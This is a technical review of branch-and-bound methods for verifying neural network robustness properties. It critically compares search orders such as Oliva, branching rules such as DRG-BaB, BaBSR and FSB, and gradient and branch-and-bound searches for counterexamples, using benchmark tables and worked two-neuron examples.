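Oliva's results point to a difference in implementation instead. The greedy and annealed versions explore the tree in different orders, yet their speedups for true properties differ by at most 0.1 on each CIFAR-10 network. If the order affected the choice of neurons, the two versions would probably differ more. A more likely cause is something both versions share and the baseline lacks, such as more efficient code around the calls to the verifier.

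Any such difference also affects the speedups for false properties. The last column of the table corrects for it by dividing the speedup for false properties by the speedup for true ones. The correction is rough because the two groups contain different problems, but it suggests that the greedy order made the search between 1.2 and 4.3 times as fast on problems the baseline could solve.

Annealed Oliva has a higher mean speedup than the greedy version for false properties on all five networks, even though it often ignores the ranking early in a run. So a fast search doesn't seem to require following the ranking strictly, at least on these problems. But the greedy version solved 29 more problems on the full set.

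### Cases where guided search was slower

Zhang and colleagues claim that Oliva's order does not degrade performance when no counterexample exists, though elsewhere they say only that it does not degrade performance significantly.

The lowest speedup was 0.02, on the larger MNIST network, where Oliva took about 50 times as long as the baseline. Oliva finished within the time limit, so the baseline must have solved the problem within about 25 seconds. This result contradicts any general claim that guidance does no harm. It contradicts the paper's narrower claim only if the property was true, which the paper doesn't report. If the property was false, the order probably led the search into the wrong branch first.

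The wide network is a clearer exception. Both versions of Oliva had mean speedups below 0.9 on true properties there, so they typically took longer than the baseline. Whatever the cause, they were slower on the problems the claim covers. If implementation made Oliva faster on the base and deep networks, it could also have slowed Oliva on this one.

For many problems on the MNIST networks, the order hardly mattered. Half of the problems that greedy Oliva solved had speedups of at most 1.04 on the smaller network and 1.10 on the larger one.

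### Which problems guided search added

If Oliva and the baseline differ only in search order, the property must be false in almost all of the 271 extra problems. Oliva could prove a true property that the baseline couldn't, but only if the baseline was close to finishing.

Zhang and colleagues don't give the verdicts for these 271 problems. Their chart of the verdicts for all 690 is based on the baseline's runs, in which every extra problem counts as unknown.

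The results on the wide network give a rough estimate of how many of its 196 properties are false. Greedy Oliva solved 131 problems and the baseline solved 40, so Oliva solved at least 91 that the baseline didn't. Few, if any, of those were probably true properties, because Oliva was slower than the baseline on true properties for this network. If none were, at least 91 of the 196 properties, or 46%, are false.

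An attack alone might have found the same violations without branch and bound. The best available evidence on this comes from NeuralSAT, which Zhang and colleagues ran with an initial random attack to catch easy violations. Greedy Oliva still solved 226 problems that NeuralSAT did not. If most of these were false properties, the random attack missed their violations.

A stronger attack that follows the network's gradients might have found more counterexamples, but neither team reports running one on the whole set. α,β-CROWN can run such an attack before it splits, but neither team says whether it did so in their tests. Some verifiers also use attacks during the search. The GPU verifier from OVAL, a University of Oxford research group, uses them to find upper bounds on the margin while it splits.

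Running a gradient attack for a few seconds on each of the 690 problems would show how many of the extra violations needed guided search. Without this test, 271 is an upper limit on the number of verdicts a user with a good attack would gain by switching from the baseline to greedy Oliva.

### How the choice of problems affects the results

Both teams used the baseline to choose their problems. Fukuda and colleagues looked for problems that were neither too easy nor too hard, judging by the size of the baseline's search trees, but the baseline still failed on 322 of the 552 problems. Zhang and colleagues adjusted ε until the baseline needed more than one call to the verifier. This didn't require the baseline to finish, and the baseline failed on 414 of the 690 problems.

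This selection removes every problem that the first call settles. All search orders take the same time on those problems, so a user who has many of them will see a smaller overall gain than the experiments suggest.

The selection doesn't obviously favour Oliva over the other tools. Oliva and the baseline share an approximate verifier, so the rule removes every problem Oliva would have solved with its first call. It keeps problems that α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT can prove immediately with different bounds.

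Many of the 690 problems are related, because they come from only 268 images, counted separately for each network. On the base network, 173 problems come from 53 images, or more than three per image. A search order that happens to suit one image may do well on several problems, so the results are less certain than they would be with 690 unrelated problems.

Zhang and colleagues describe a procedure that moves on to the next image once it finds a suitable ε, which would give one problem per image. They don't explain where the additional problems come from. The two versions of their paper also give different image counts. The conference version, *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of BaB Trees* (Zhang, Fukuda and colleagues, 2025), lists 40 images for the wide network and 53 for the deep one, while the other version reverses these numbers.

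The measured speedup probably depends more on the choice of baseline than on the choice of problems. The tests of λ suggest that a plain depth-first search might achieve much of the same speedup over a breadth-first baseline, but neither team ran plain depth-first search on the full set of problems.

### Running α,β-CROWN without a GPU

Both teams ran every tool on a machine with an eight-core processor and 16 gigabytes of memory, and they list no GPU. This setup suits Oliva and ABONN but not α,β-CROWN, which is designed for GPUs, so the results are a poor guide to how α,β-CROWN would compare in normal use.

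Hardware could matter a lot, judging by the size of the baseline's search trees. According to the conference version of the Oliva paper, more than half of them had between 100 and 1,000 sub-problems. At the speed Wang and colleagues measured on a small CIFAR-10 network, a GPU verifier would get through 1,000 sub-problems in less than half a second. It would be slower on a larger network and might need more splits because of looser bounds, but it would have 1,000 seconds to finish.

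α,β-CROWN also used a different rule for choosing which neurons to branch on: kFSB, rather than the DeepSplit rule used in Oliva and the baseline. The comparison with α,β-CROWN therefore combines the effects of search order, branching rule, type of bound and hardware. Only the comparison with the baseline comes close to measuring the effect of search order alone.

Even without a GPU, α,β-CROWN solved more problems than the breadth-first baseline in both experiments, by 19 in one and 31 in the other.

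### ABONN compared with Oliva

ABONN and greedy Oliva were tested on different problems, so their totals aren't directly comparable. On the base, deep and wide networks, ABONN solved 92%, 56% and 74% of its problems and greedy Oliva solved 89%, 64% and 67%, so neither was consistently ahead.

In the direct comparison on 34 false properties described earlier, annealed Oliva did better than ABONN on many of the harder ones, but it had more computing time. The conference version of the Oliva paper leaves this comparison out.

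A fairer test would give both verifiers the same total time and include true properties.

### A 2026 test with the opposite result

A later test by a team that includes three of Oliva's developers reversed the ranking of Oliva and α,β-CROWN. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced a verifier called BMiner and compared it with both tools. They used 100 problems for each of the same five network types, again with a 1,000-second limit and an eight-core machine.

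| Network | Proved by Oliva | Refuted by Oliva | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Refuted by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 512 neurons | 72 | 7 | 89 | 4 |
| MNIST, 1,024 neurons | 39 | 10 | 51 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 base | 69 | 10 | 83 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 deep | 53 | 8 | 71 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 wide | 51 | 9 | 70 | 1 |
| All | 284 | 44 | 364 | 7 |

α,β-CROWN solved 371 of the 500 problems and Oliva 328. In the 2025 experiment, α,β-CROWN had solved 307 of 690 and greedy Oliva 539. A GPU can't explain the reversal, because Ren and colleagues list only CPUs as well.

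Oliva found at least 37 violations that α,β-CROWN missed, while α,β-CROWN proved 80 more properties than Oliva did. This fits the purpose of Oliva's search order, which is to find violations. Ren and colleagues now describe Oliva as a falsifier, a tool meant mainly for that purpose. They don't say whether α,β-CROWN ran an attack first, so the seven violations it found may understate what it can find.

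The mix of problems could explain the reversal, because most of the properties in the new test were true. The faster of BMiner's two versions proved 373 of the 500 properties, so at most 127 (25%) can be false. In the 2025 experiment, if all 271 extra problems were violations, at least 39% of the properties were false. On the wide network, at most 28% of the properties in the new test can be false, compared with the earlier estimate of at least 46%.

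Ren and colleagues don't explain how they chose their problems, so the sets may well differ this much. If they differ less, many of the extra problems in 2025 must have been true properties, and a change of search order can't explain why Oliva solved them and the baseline didn't. Running the breadth-first baseline on the new set would help decide between these explanations.

The same paper gives some support to one assumption behind the ranking, that α,β-CROWN's score doesn't fall when it splits a sub-problem. Ren and colleagues found that the score stayed the same or rose in 96.6% to 99.9% of cases, depending on the network. This check compares scores within one branch, so it doesn't test the comparison between separate branches that a search order relies on.

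Neither 2025 experiment appears to have been independently replicated. Reviewers at ECOOP, the conference that published Zhang and colleagues' paper, evaluated Oliva's code and data. Their review is useful evidence about the software, but a separate team hasn't repeated the comparison with its own problems and baselines. Both teams have made their code and data public, so others could count verifier calls separately for true and false properties. If the order is the only difference, the counts should match for true properties, and any speedup on those properties must come from the implementation.

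## Choosing where to split with a spurious counterexample

The branching rule determines which sub-problems exist, so improving it can shorten the proof of a true property, whereas improving the search order usually can't. In DRG-BaB, published in March 2026, Li and colleagues choose the neuron to split by measuring the relaxation errors at the spurious counterexample. They took the idea from counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which other neural network verifiers already used in a different form.

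### Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement

This method, CEGAR for short, comes from model checking, the automatic verification of hardware and software designs. Li and colleagues credit it to a paper that Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues published in 2000. A verifier that uses it works on a simplified system and adds detail only where a false alarm shows the need:

1. Build an abstraction, a simpler system that allows every behaviour of the real one and possibly some others.
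2. Try to prove the property for the abstraction. A proof also covers the real system.
3. If this produces a counterexample, run it on the real system. If it violates the property there, the property is false and the search stops.
4. Otherwise, refine the abstraction so that it no longer allows this counterexample, and return to step 2.

Branch and bound follows almost the same steps, with the relaxation as the abstraction and the split as the refinement. In step 4, however, ordinary branch and bound does not use the spurious counterexample to choose what to refine.

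Neural network verifiers based on CEGAR have traditionally simplified the network itself. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) merges neurons in the same layer. The merged neuron's outgoing weight is the sum of the original outgoing weights, and each incoming weight is either the smaller or the larger of the originals (*Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning*, 2022).

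For example, suppose two neurons compute ReLU(2a + b) and ReLU(a + 3b) from nonnegative earlier outputs a and b, and both enter the margin with weight −1. A single neuron that computes ReLU(2a + 3b), with weight −2, can replace them. At a = 1 and b = 0, the original pair lowers the margin by 3 and the merged neuron lowers it by 4. The merged network can understate the margin but never overstate it.

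Merging works only for neurons that affect the output in the same direction. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) describes a preparatory step that splits the other neurons into copies without changing the network's output. After finding a spurious counterexample, the verifier separates merged neurons until that input no longer violates the property. *Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022) reports that a later version of this approach significantly sped up two exact verifiers, Marabou and Planet, especially on difficult problems.

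Each round of this loop needs an exact check of the merged network, which is slow. *CLEVEREST* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) replaces most of these checks with an attack, which uses gradients to search for a counterexample. A heavily merged network has many false counterexamples, so the attack often finds one quickly. The tool then refines the network and attacks again, and runs the exact check with Marabou only when the attack fails.

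Zhao and colleagues tested the tool on 90 true properties of collision avoidance networks, with a limit of three hours each. It solved 62, compared with 41 for the older tool it extends. It called Marabou an average of 1.00 times per property, the minimum for a true property, compared with 2.24 for the older tool. But much of the gain came from avoiding a software fault. In the older tool, Marabou wrongly reported that 28 merged networks had no counterexample. Zhao and colleagues also used attacks to decide how far to merge, and with this change alone the older tool avoided the fault and solved 55 properties. Replacing exact checks with attacks then added only seven more.

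A spurious counterexample can also guide refinement without merging. *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (2020) uses the whole region where the relaxation allows a violation, instead of a single input. It adds the violation to the linear program as a constraint to shrink the region. If no solution remains, the property is proved.

In the two-neuron example, the relaxation allows a violation only where its linear bound, −1.5·x1 + 0.25·x2, is zero or less. Any real violation must therefore satisfy x1 ≥ x2/6. Within that part of the square, the lowest possible neuron inputs are about −1.17 and −0.83 instead of −2. This shrinks the triangles and raises the verifier score from −1.75 to about −1.22 without a split.

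### The directional relaxation gap

DRG-BaB leaves the network intact and refines the relaxation by splitting neurons. After a failed proof, it reads x̂ off the linear bound and runs the real network on it. If x̂ is spurious, each unstable neuron gets the score

- |a|·e(z) if a is negative
- 0 otherwise.

Here a is the neuron's coefficient in the linear bound, z is the input it receives at x̂, and e(z) is the height of the upper line above the neuron's real output. The verifier splits the neuron with the highest score. Li and colleagues call this score the directional relaxation gap.

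For a neuron with a negative coefficient, |a|·e(z) is exactly its share of the gap between the real margin and the linear bound at x̂. In the two-neuron example, x̂ is (1, −1). The first neuron has a coefficient of −2 and an error of 1, so its score is 2. The second has a coefficient of −1 and no error, so its score is 0. The rule therefore splits the first neuron. The table compares the two possible splits:

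| Neuron to split | Half | Verifier score | Suspect input | Real margin there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | 0.25 | (1, −1) | 0.25 |
| First | x1 + x2 ≥ 0 | −1.25 | (1, 1) | −0.25 |
| Second | x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | −1.75 | (1, −1) | 0.25 |
| Second | x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | −0.25 | (1, 1) | −0.25 |

Splitting the first neuron lets the verifier prove the property in one half and find the real counterexample in the other. Splitting the second neuron also lets it find the real counterexample, but the other half keeps the original score of −1.75 and the same spurious counterexample.

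The choice saves work when the property is true. Suppose the margin starts from 4.5 instead of 3, which raises every score by 1.5. The original problem then scores −0.25. Splitting the first neuron gives scores of 1.75 and 0.25, so the proof takes three calls to the approximate verifier. Splitting the second gives −0.25 and 1.25, so the verifier has to split again and needs five calls in total.

### What one input can miss

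The score predicts how much a split raises the bound at x̂, but a proof needs a higher bound everywhere. In the original example, splitting the first neuron raises the bound at (1, −1) by 2, as the score predicts. But in the half with x1 + x2 ≥ 0, the lowest bound rises by only 0.5, because the minimum moves to (1, 1).

Splitting the neuron that contributes the most error at the input with the lowest bound can be a poor choice when several inputs have similar bounds. Suppose the bound is −0.9 at input P, where neuron A contributes an error of 1.0 and neuron B contributes 0.95. At input Q, the bound is −0.85 and only B contributes error, again 0.95. The rule splits A because P has the lower bound and A contributes more error there. If the split only removes A's error, the bound at Q stays at −0.85. Splitting B would have raised both bounds above zero.

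Deeper in the search, x̂ may lie outside the sub-problem, because the formula for x̂ doesn't include the constraints from earlier splits. The rule may then choose a neuron because of an error at an input that the search has already excluded from this branch. Li and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

### Why only the upper line counts

When a neuron has a positive coefficient, the bound uses its lower line, α·z. The verifier can adjust the slope α to reduce the error, but the neuron's range fixes the upper line. Li and colleagues therefore use splits only for errors that adjusting α can't reduce.

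The one-neuron network from earlier, m(x) = 1 − (x1 + x2) + 3·ReLU(x1 + x2), shows why. With α = 0, a rule that counted errors in the lower line would score the neuron 3 × 2 = 6 and split it, although changing α to 1/3 proves the property without a split.

For a network with one hidden layer, the argument is exact if the verifier finds the best slopes. The linear program puts the output of each neuron with a positive coefficient on the lower edges of its triangle, which match the real ReLU. These neurons therefore don't loosen the linear program's score, and bound propagation with the best slopes reaches the same score.

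In deeper networks, the argument is only approximate. Each slope has to work for many inputs, and the verifier stops adjusting the slopes after a limited number of steps, so the lower lines can still have some error, which the rule doesn't account for. If every unstable neuron has a positive coefficient, all the scores are zero. The paper gives no rule for choosing among them in that case, though splitting any of them would keep the search complete.

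### BaBSR and FSB

Li and colleagues compare their rule with BaBSR and FSB, two rules that don't use the spurious counterexample. Both approximate strong branching, a method from integer programming that bounds both halves of every possible split before choosing one. For a network with 6,244 unstable neurons, strong branching would compute 12,488 bounds for a single decision.

BaBSR, which Bunel and colleagues introduced, estimates the improvement with a formula. Let v be the neuron's coefficient with its sign reversed, and b the constant that the neuron adds to its weighted sum. The slope of the upper line is r = u/(u − l), and its widest gap above the ReLU is h = −l·u/(u − l). The score is

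| min( r·v·b, (r − 1)·v·b ) + max(v, 0)·h |.

The two terms inside the minimum estimate how the constant b affects the bound if the neuron is inactive or active. The last term is the error that the split removes. The formula leaves out the effect on earlier layers, which Bunel and colleagues found is usually smaller when the weights in each layer have similar sizes. One backward pass gives the scores for all neurons.

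When b is zero, the BaBSR score is the size of the coefficient times the widest gap, counting only neurons with negative coefficients. In the two-neuron example this gives 2 and 1, so BaBSR also splits the first neuron. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) describes the same product as BaBSR's backup score, used when the main scores are all small. DRG-BaB's formula differs from this backup score mainly in using the gap at x̂ instead of the widest gap.

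De Palma and colleagues introduced FSB, short for filtered smart branching. It uses cheap scores to make a shortlist, then tests each candidate:

1. From each hidden layer, take the neuron with the highest main score, using a modified version of BaBSR's formula, and the neuron with the highest backup score.
2. For each candidate, compute a quick lower bound for both halves of the split.
3. Split the candidate whose weaker half has the highest bound.

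A network with six hidden layers has at most 12 candidates, so one decision requires up to 24 quick bound computations. In the two-neuron example, the weaker half scores −1.25 after splitting the first neuron and −1.75 after splitting the second, so the first is also the better choice by this test. Unlike DRG-BaB, FSB measures the effect on the lowest bound in each half, so it accounts for a minimum that moves to another input.

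### A wide neuron and a narrow one

Li and colleagues motivate their rule with the two neurons described earlier, whose inputs range from −2 to 18 and from −4 to 4. At the spurious counterexample, the inputs are 8 and 0, so the upper line exceeds the true output by 18·(8 + 2)/20 − 8 = 1 for the neuron with the wider range and by 4·(0 + 4)/8 − 0 = 2 for the other.

The paper gives both neurons a weight of 1. The coefficients must be negative, because otherwise the paper's formula would make both scores zero. With coefficients of −1, the scores are 1 and 2, so DRG-BaB splits the narrow neuron.

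They argue that a rule based on width or average sensitivity would choose the wide neuron. A width rule would, but BaBSR might not. The widest gap is 2·18/20 = 1.8 for the wide neuron and 4·4/8 = 2 for the narrow one, so BaBSR also chooses the narrow neuron if the neurons' constants are zero.

The two rules would choose different neurons if the second neuron's range were slightly narrower. With a range of −3 to 3, its widest gap would be 1.5, so BaBSR would choose the wide neuron, whose widest gap is 1.8. At the spurious counterexample, the error would be 1 for the wide neuron and 1.5 for the narrow one, so DRG-BaB would still choose the narrow one.

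### Results against BaBSR and FSB

Li and colleagues added their rule to α,β-CROWN and compared it with BaBSR and FSB on a single GPU. The table gives mean results, including problems on which the verifier ran out of time:

| Network | Branches, BaBSR | Branches, DRG-BaB | Branches, FSB | Seconds, BaBSR | Seconds, DRG-BaB | Seconds, FSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 | 8 | 6 | 9.80 | 7.07 | 10.27 |
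| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 | 52,884 | 19,768 | 25.18 | 30.90 | 19.61 |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 | 48,757 | 34,936 | 40.66 | 29.37 | 26.11 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 | 996 | 651 | 8.53 | 9.64 | 8.40 |

On the Deep network, DRG-BaB needed about 200 times fewer branches than BaBSR but reduced the mean running time by only 28%. At least half of the problems needed no more than one branch with either rule, so a small number of problems must account for most of BaBSR's branches.

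On the Wide and Base networks, the mean number of branches mainly reflects how many problems timed out. Dividing the total running times by the means shows that each CIFAR-10 set contains 100 problems, which makes it possible to estimate the total number of branches:

| Network and rule | Timeouts | Total branches | Total divided by timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide, BaBSR | 3 | 3.4 million | 1.1 million |
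| Wide, DRG-BaB | 4 | 5.3 million | 1.3 million |
| Wide, FSB | 2 | 2.0 million | 1.0 million |
| Base, BaBSR | 5 | 6.3 million | 1.3 million |
| Base, DRG-BaB | 4 | 4.9 million | 1.2 million |
| Base, FSB | 3 | 3.5 million | 1.2 million |

The last column is nearly constant, as it would be if almost all the branches came from the problems that timed out. Another of the paper's experiments supports this, since DRG-BaB averaged only 227 branches on Wide and 578 on Base on problems that both it and a variant of it solved. DRG-BaB's higher mean on Wide is therefore probably due to having four timeouts instead of three. The number of branches in an unfinished run also depends on how fast the verifier processes them, so it is a poor measure of the quality of the splits.

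DRG-BaB was at least as fast as BaBSR on 98% of the Deep problems, 93% of the Wide ones and 82% of the Base ones. Its median time was also lower than FSB's on all four networks, for example 3.04 seconds compared with 3.43 on Wide.

FSB did better than DRG-BaB on the hard problems. It had the fewest timeouts on Wide and Base, and a lower mean time on every network except Deep. Li and colleagues treat FSB as a reference rather than a direct competitor because it needs more computation and memory for each decision. But FSB is the more relevant comparison for users of α,β-CROWN, because *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* describes it as the state-of-the-art rule in that tool.

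### Which parts of the score matter

Li and colleagues also tested versions of DRG-BaB with one part of the score replaced. The table gives the mean number of branches:

| Version | CIFAR-10 Deep | CIFAR-10 Wide |
|---|---|---|
| Full DRG-BaB | 8 | 52,884 |
| Gap at the centre of the input region | 11 | 79,847 |
| Intercept of the relaxation, the same for every input | 11,385 | 96,097 |
| Gradient of the real network instead of the coefficient | 310,939 | 695,209 |

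Replacing the coefficient with the real gradient had by far the largest effect. A neuron that is inactive at x̂ has a gradient of zero, so this version gives it a score of zero, however loose its upper line is. For example, a neuron with a range from −4 to 4 and an input of −1 has an error of 1.5 but a score of zero. Li and colleagues also suggest that gradients become unreliable in deep networks.

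The version that uses the centre directly tests whether the spurious counterexample helps. In a robustness problem, the centre is normally the original image, so using it requires no search for a suspect input. On Deep, this version needed 11 branches, compared with 8 for the version that uses the counterexample and 1,699 for BaBSR. Almost all the improvement over BaBSR on that network is therefore possible without the counterexample.

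On Wide, using the centre instead of the counterexample increased the mean number of branches by 51%, but the median was 4 either way. The increase totals 2.7 million branches over 100 problems, about as many as two extra timeouts would produce, so it is weak evidence that the counterexample is a better guide. Comparing the two versions problem by problem, counting only solved problems, would give a clearer answer.

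Li and colleagues did make such a comparison for the restriction to upper lines. They ran DRG-BaB against a symmetric version that also counts errors in the lower lines for neurons with positive coefficients:

| Network | Fewer branches with upper lines only | Equal | Fewer branches with both lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Base | 61 | 34 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 49 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 14 | 86 | 0 |
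| Sum of the rows | 124 | 167 | 1 |

The paper prints totals of 63, 133 and 0, which don't match its rows. They are the sums for Wide and Deep alone, so they seem to omit the Base network. The overall running times in a related table have the same problem. The correct totals still favour the restriction, which gave fewer branches in 124 of the 125 problems where the versions differed.

Among problems that both versions solved, the restriction reduced the mean number of branches from 43,855 to 578 on Base, from 1,334 to 227 on Wide and from 976 to 9 on Deep. The evidence for the restriction is therefore much stronger than the evidence for using the counterexample, but the restriction is less novel, because BaBSR's backup score already counts only neurons with negative coefficients.

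### Looking more than one split ahead

*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* instead extends FSB by spending more computation on each decision. It treats FSB as a search one split deep and tests a search two splits deep, in which the verifier splits again after each trial split and scores the results. Because this takes much more computation, the verifier does it only near the top of the search tree, where a bad split affects the most sub-problems.

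In α,β-CROWN, the rule combines the scores S1 and S2 of the two halves with the immediate score S0:

S0 + λ·S1·S2 / (S1 + S2 + 1).

The weight λ here controls how much the later splits count, and is unrelated to the λ in counterexample potentiality. The product favours splits that help both halves. Scores of 5 and 5 give a fraction of 25/11, or about 2.3, while scores of 9 and 1 give 9/11, or about 0.8.

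Trial splits can also show that other neurons don't need to be split. If a neuron's input is never negative in either half, it is never negative in the original sub-problem, so the verifier can treat it as active. The Marabou implementation uses this, but the α,β-CROWN implementation does not, because narrowing a neuron's input range can loosen CROWN's bounds.

They report consistent speedups in both tools and up to 57% more solved problems. The method still needs a fast rule to make the shortlist. In α,β-CROWN that rule is BaBSR, which DRG-BaB's score could replace. The trial splits would then detect cases in which a neuron causes most of the error at x̂ but splitting it barely raises the lowest bound.

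## Searching for a real violation near a false alarm

A suspect input may lie close to a real violation, so a verifier can also start an attack from it. A short search along the network's gradient takes little compute, and if it finds a violation, the verification run ends.

### From the suspect input to a nearby violation

The search repeats four steps:

1. If a coordinate of the input lies outside the region, move it to the nearest end of its range.
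2. Run the real network. If the margin is zero or less, stop, because the input is a real counterexample.
3. Compute the gradient of the margin, which shows how a small change in each coordinate would affect it.
4. Change every coordinate by a fixed step η in the direction that lowers the margin, and go back to step 1.

As a formula, each round sets

x ← clip( x − η·sign(∇m(x)) ).

This is projected gradient descent (PGD), the most common attack, except that PGD usually starts from random points. Step 1 matters even when the input comes from a linear programming solver, because rounding can put it just outside the region. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues accepted a counterexample only if its input met the specification exactly. The search can ignore the constraints added by earlier splits, because a counterexample anywhere in the original region counts.

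In the two-neuron example, x̂ is (1, −1), where the real margin is 0.25. The first neuron receives exactly 0 there, so the gradient depends on how the software treats a ReLU at zero. If it treats the neuron as active, the margin is 3 − 3·x1 − 0.25·x2, and the gradient step would raise both coordinates, but only x2 can increase. With η = 0.5, the search moves first to (1, −0.5), where the margin is 0.125, and then to (1, 0), which is a real counterexample because the margin is 0.

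Most machine learning libraries instead take the slope of a ReLU at zero to be 0, which treats the neuron as inactive. The margin is then 3 − x1 + 1.75·x2, so the search can only make progress by raising x1 or lowering x2. Both are already at their limits, so it stays at (1, −1). Starting from the centre of the square doesn't help, because the search moves through (0, −0.5) and (0.5, −1) to the same corner. But a small random shift of the starting point makes the first neuron active about half the time, and the search then succeeds. Attacks use random restarts for this reason.

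Verifiers differ in how much computation they use for this search. The one in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) only tests the inputs at which the relaxed bound is lowest, without taking gradient steps. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) describes a verifier that repeatedly runs a gradient attack, MI-FGSM, with different settings. MI-FGSM adds earlier gradients to the current one, which can help the search escape a shallow local optimum.

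### Neurify and VeriNet

*Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) introduced Neurify, which tests suspect inputs but doesn't search around them. Neurify follows the usual branch-and-bound loop. It uses a linear program to search for an input that violates the property in the relaxed network, and it splits the unstable neuron with the largest effect on the output.

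With a one-hour limit on a convolutional digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, Neurify found 476 violations, proved 91 properties and timed out on 233. On a steering network for a self-driving car with 10,276 ReLUs, it found 82 violations, proved 80 properties and timed out on 58.

Testing alone works best when violations are common. On 100 images for the digit classifier, the number of timeouts rose and then fell as the region grew:

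| ε (in the paper's units) | Timeouts |
|---|---|
| 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 12 |
| 10 | 90 |
| 15 | 80 |
| 25 | 45 |

Wang, Pei and colleagues saw a similar pattern on another digit network. They explain that as regions grow, the bounds first become looser, and then counterexamples become common enough to find easily. A local search should help most for regions of intermediate size, where violations exist but the solver's solutions are rarely real violations.

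Henriksen and Lomuscio (2020), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, added a search for real violations near false alarms. Their verifier, VeriNet, starts gradient descent from the spurious solutions of its linear programs. On MNIST networks, it was about ten times as fast as the best complete verifiers on true properties and about a thousand times as fast on false ones. It found every violation in less than a second, while comparable tools timed out after an hour on several of them.

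VeriNet also has a new branching rule, so the thousandfold speedup doesn't measure the local search alone. But a better branching rule should help with true properties too, and the gain there was only tenfold, so much of the remaining factor of 100 probably comes from the local search.

VeriNet later incorporated DeepSplit, the branching rule that ABONN and Oliva use, according to its entry in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021). Adding their search order to VeriNet would show how much that order helps a verifier that already searches around its false alarms.

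### Removing the errors instead of moving the input

Gradient descent searches the exact network for a violation. The verifier Marabou can instead start with a violation in the relaxed network and try to find one where the relaxed and exact networks agree. *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (2022) introduced this method.

For a ReLU with input z and relaxed output y, the error is

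min( y, y − z ).

The first value is the error if the neuron is inactive, and the second is the error if it is active. When the errors of all neurons add up to zero, the relaxed network agrees with the real one and the suspect input is a real counterexample. The minimum in the formula makes the sum too complicated for a linear program, so the search guesses which value applies to each neuron:

1. Guess whether each unstable neuron is active or inactive.
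2. Use a linear program to minimise the sum of the errors, subject to the relaxation and to a margin of zero or less.
3. If the sum is zero, report the counterexample.
4. Otherwise change the guess for one neuron and solve again. Keep the change if the sum falls, and occasionally even if it rises.
5. After a set number of failed attempts, split a neuron.

Suppose the search in the two-neuron example first sets the neuron with input x1 + x2 to inactive and the other to active. The smallest possible sum is then 0.125, at (1, −1), and all of the error is in the inactive neuron. Switching that neuron to active lowers the smallest sum to zero, for instance at (1, 1), which is a real counterexample. The search solves two linear programs and uses no gradient, so it isn't affected by the kink at (1, −1) where gradient descent gets stuck.

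The new procedure solved 730 of 990 problems, compared with 263 for Marabou's older Reluplex procedure. On one traffic sign benchmark, both solved all 90 problems, but the new procedure took 13,456 seconds and Reluplex took 62,590. The results don't show how much of the gain came from finding violations, because they don't separate false properties from true ones and the new procedure also chooses its splits differently. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu et al., 2024) extended the method to every piecewise-linear activation function the tool supports.

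### Branch and bound as an attack

Gradient attacks can miss violations no matter how long they run, because they may keep returning to the same local minima. *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) therefore searches over the signs of the neurons instead of the input. Its method, BaB-Attack, starts with PGD from random points and saves the inputs with the lowest positive margins in a pool. It then runs two searches in parallel.

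On the GPU, a search from the top of the tree repeats these steps:

1. Split each selected sub-problem D times, which gives 2^D smaller ones, and bound them all together.
2. Discard those with positive scores. Choose K of the rest at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(−T·p̂).
3. Pass promising sub-problems to an exact solver on the CPU, and continue splitting the K selected ones.

A second search runs on the CPU, starting from inputs in the pool. It fixes most neurons at the signs they have for a given input and uses the exact solver to look for a violation among the possible sign patterns of the others. On the GPU, when several inputs in the pool give a neuron the same sign, BaB-Attack can fix that sign and move much deeper into the search tree at once. The pool ranks inputs by their real margin, so loose bounds can't distort the ranking as they can distort counterexample potentiality.

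The default value of T is 0.1. With the formula as printed, a sub-problem with a score of −2 is only e^0.1, or about 1.1, times as likely to be picked first as one with a score of −1, so the choice among sub-problems with similar scores is almost random. But T is described as a temperature, and scores are usually divided by a temperature. If the code does this, the ratio is about 22,000 and the choice is almost greedy.

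Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that worst-bound-first search is unsuitable for finding violations because it usually produces a wide, shallow tree. Greedy Oliva used nearly that order on large networks and still found many violations, so the objection can't always hold. BaB-Attack avoids the problem by going D levels deeper in every round, whatever the scores are. It isn't complete unless it later returns to the sub-problems it skipped.

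The tests used unusually hard problems. Zhang's slides for the conference talk, *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*, define them as problems that no verifier could prove and that neither AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, nor PGD with 500 restarts of 1,000 steps each could refute. BaB-Attack found violations among them and was about ten times as fast as an exact solver given the whole problem. This shows that strong gradient attacks miss some violations, but it doesn't show how often, because the problems were chosen for their difficulty. The slides also say that BaB-Attack is now part of α,β-CROWN.

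### Which stage comes first

Most verifiers try methods that take little compute before branch and bound. The verifier in *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019) starts with a gradient search and uses a policy learned from training problems to decide how to combine that search with proof attempts. The verifier in *PEREGRiNN* (2020) instead starts by running the network on random inputs from the region.

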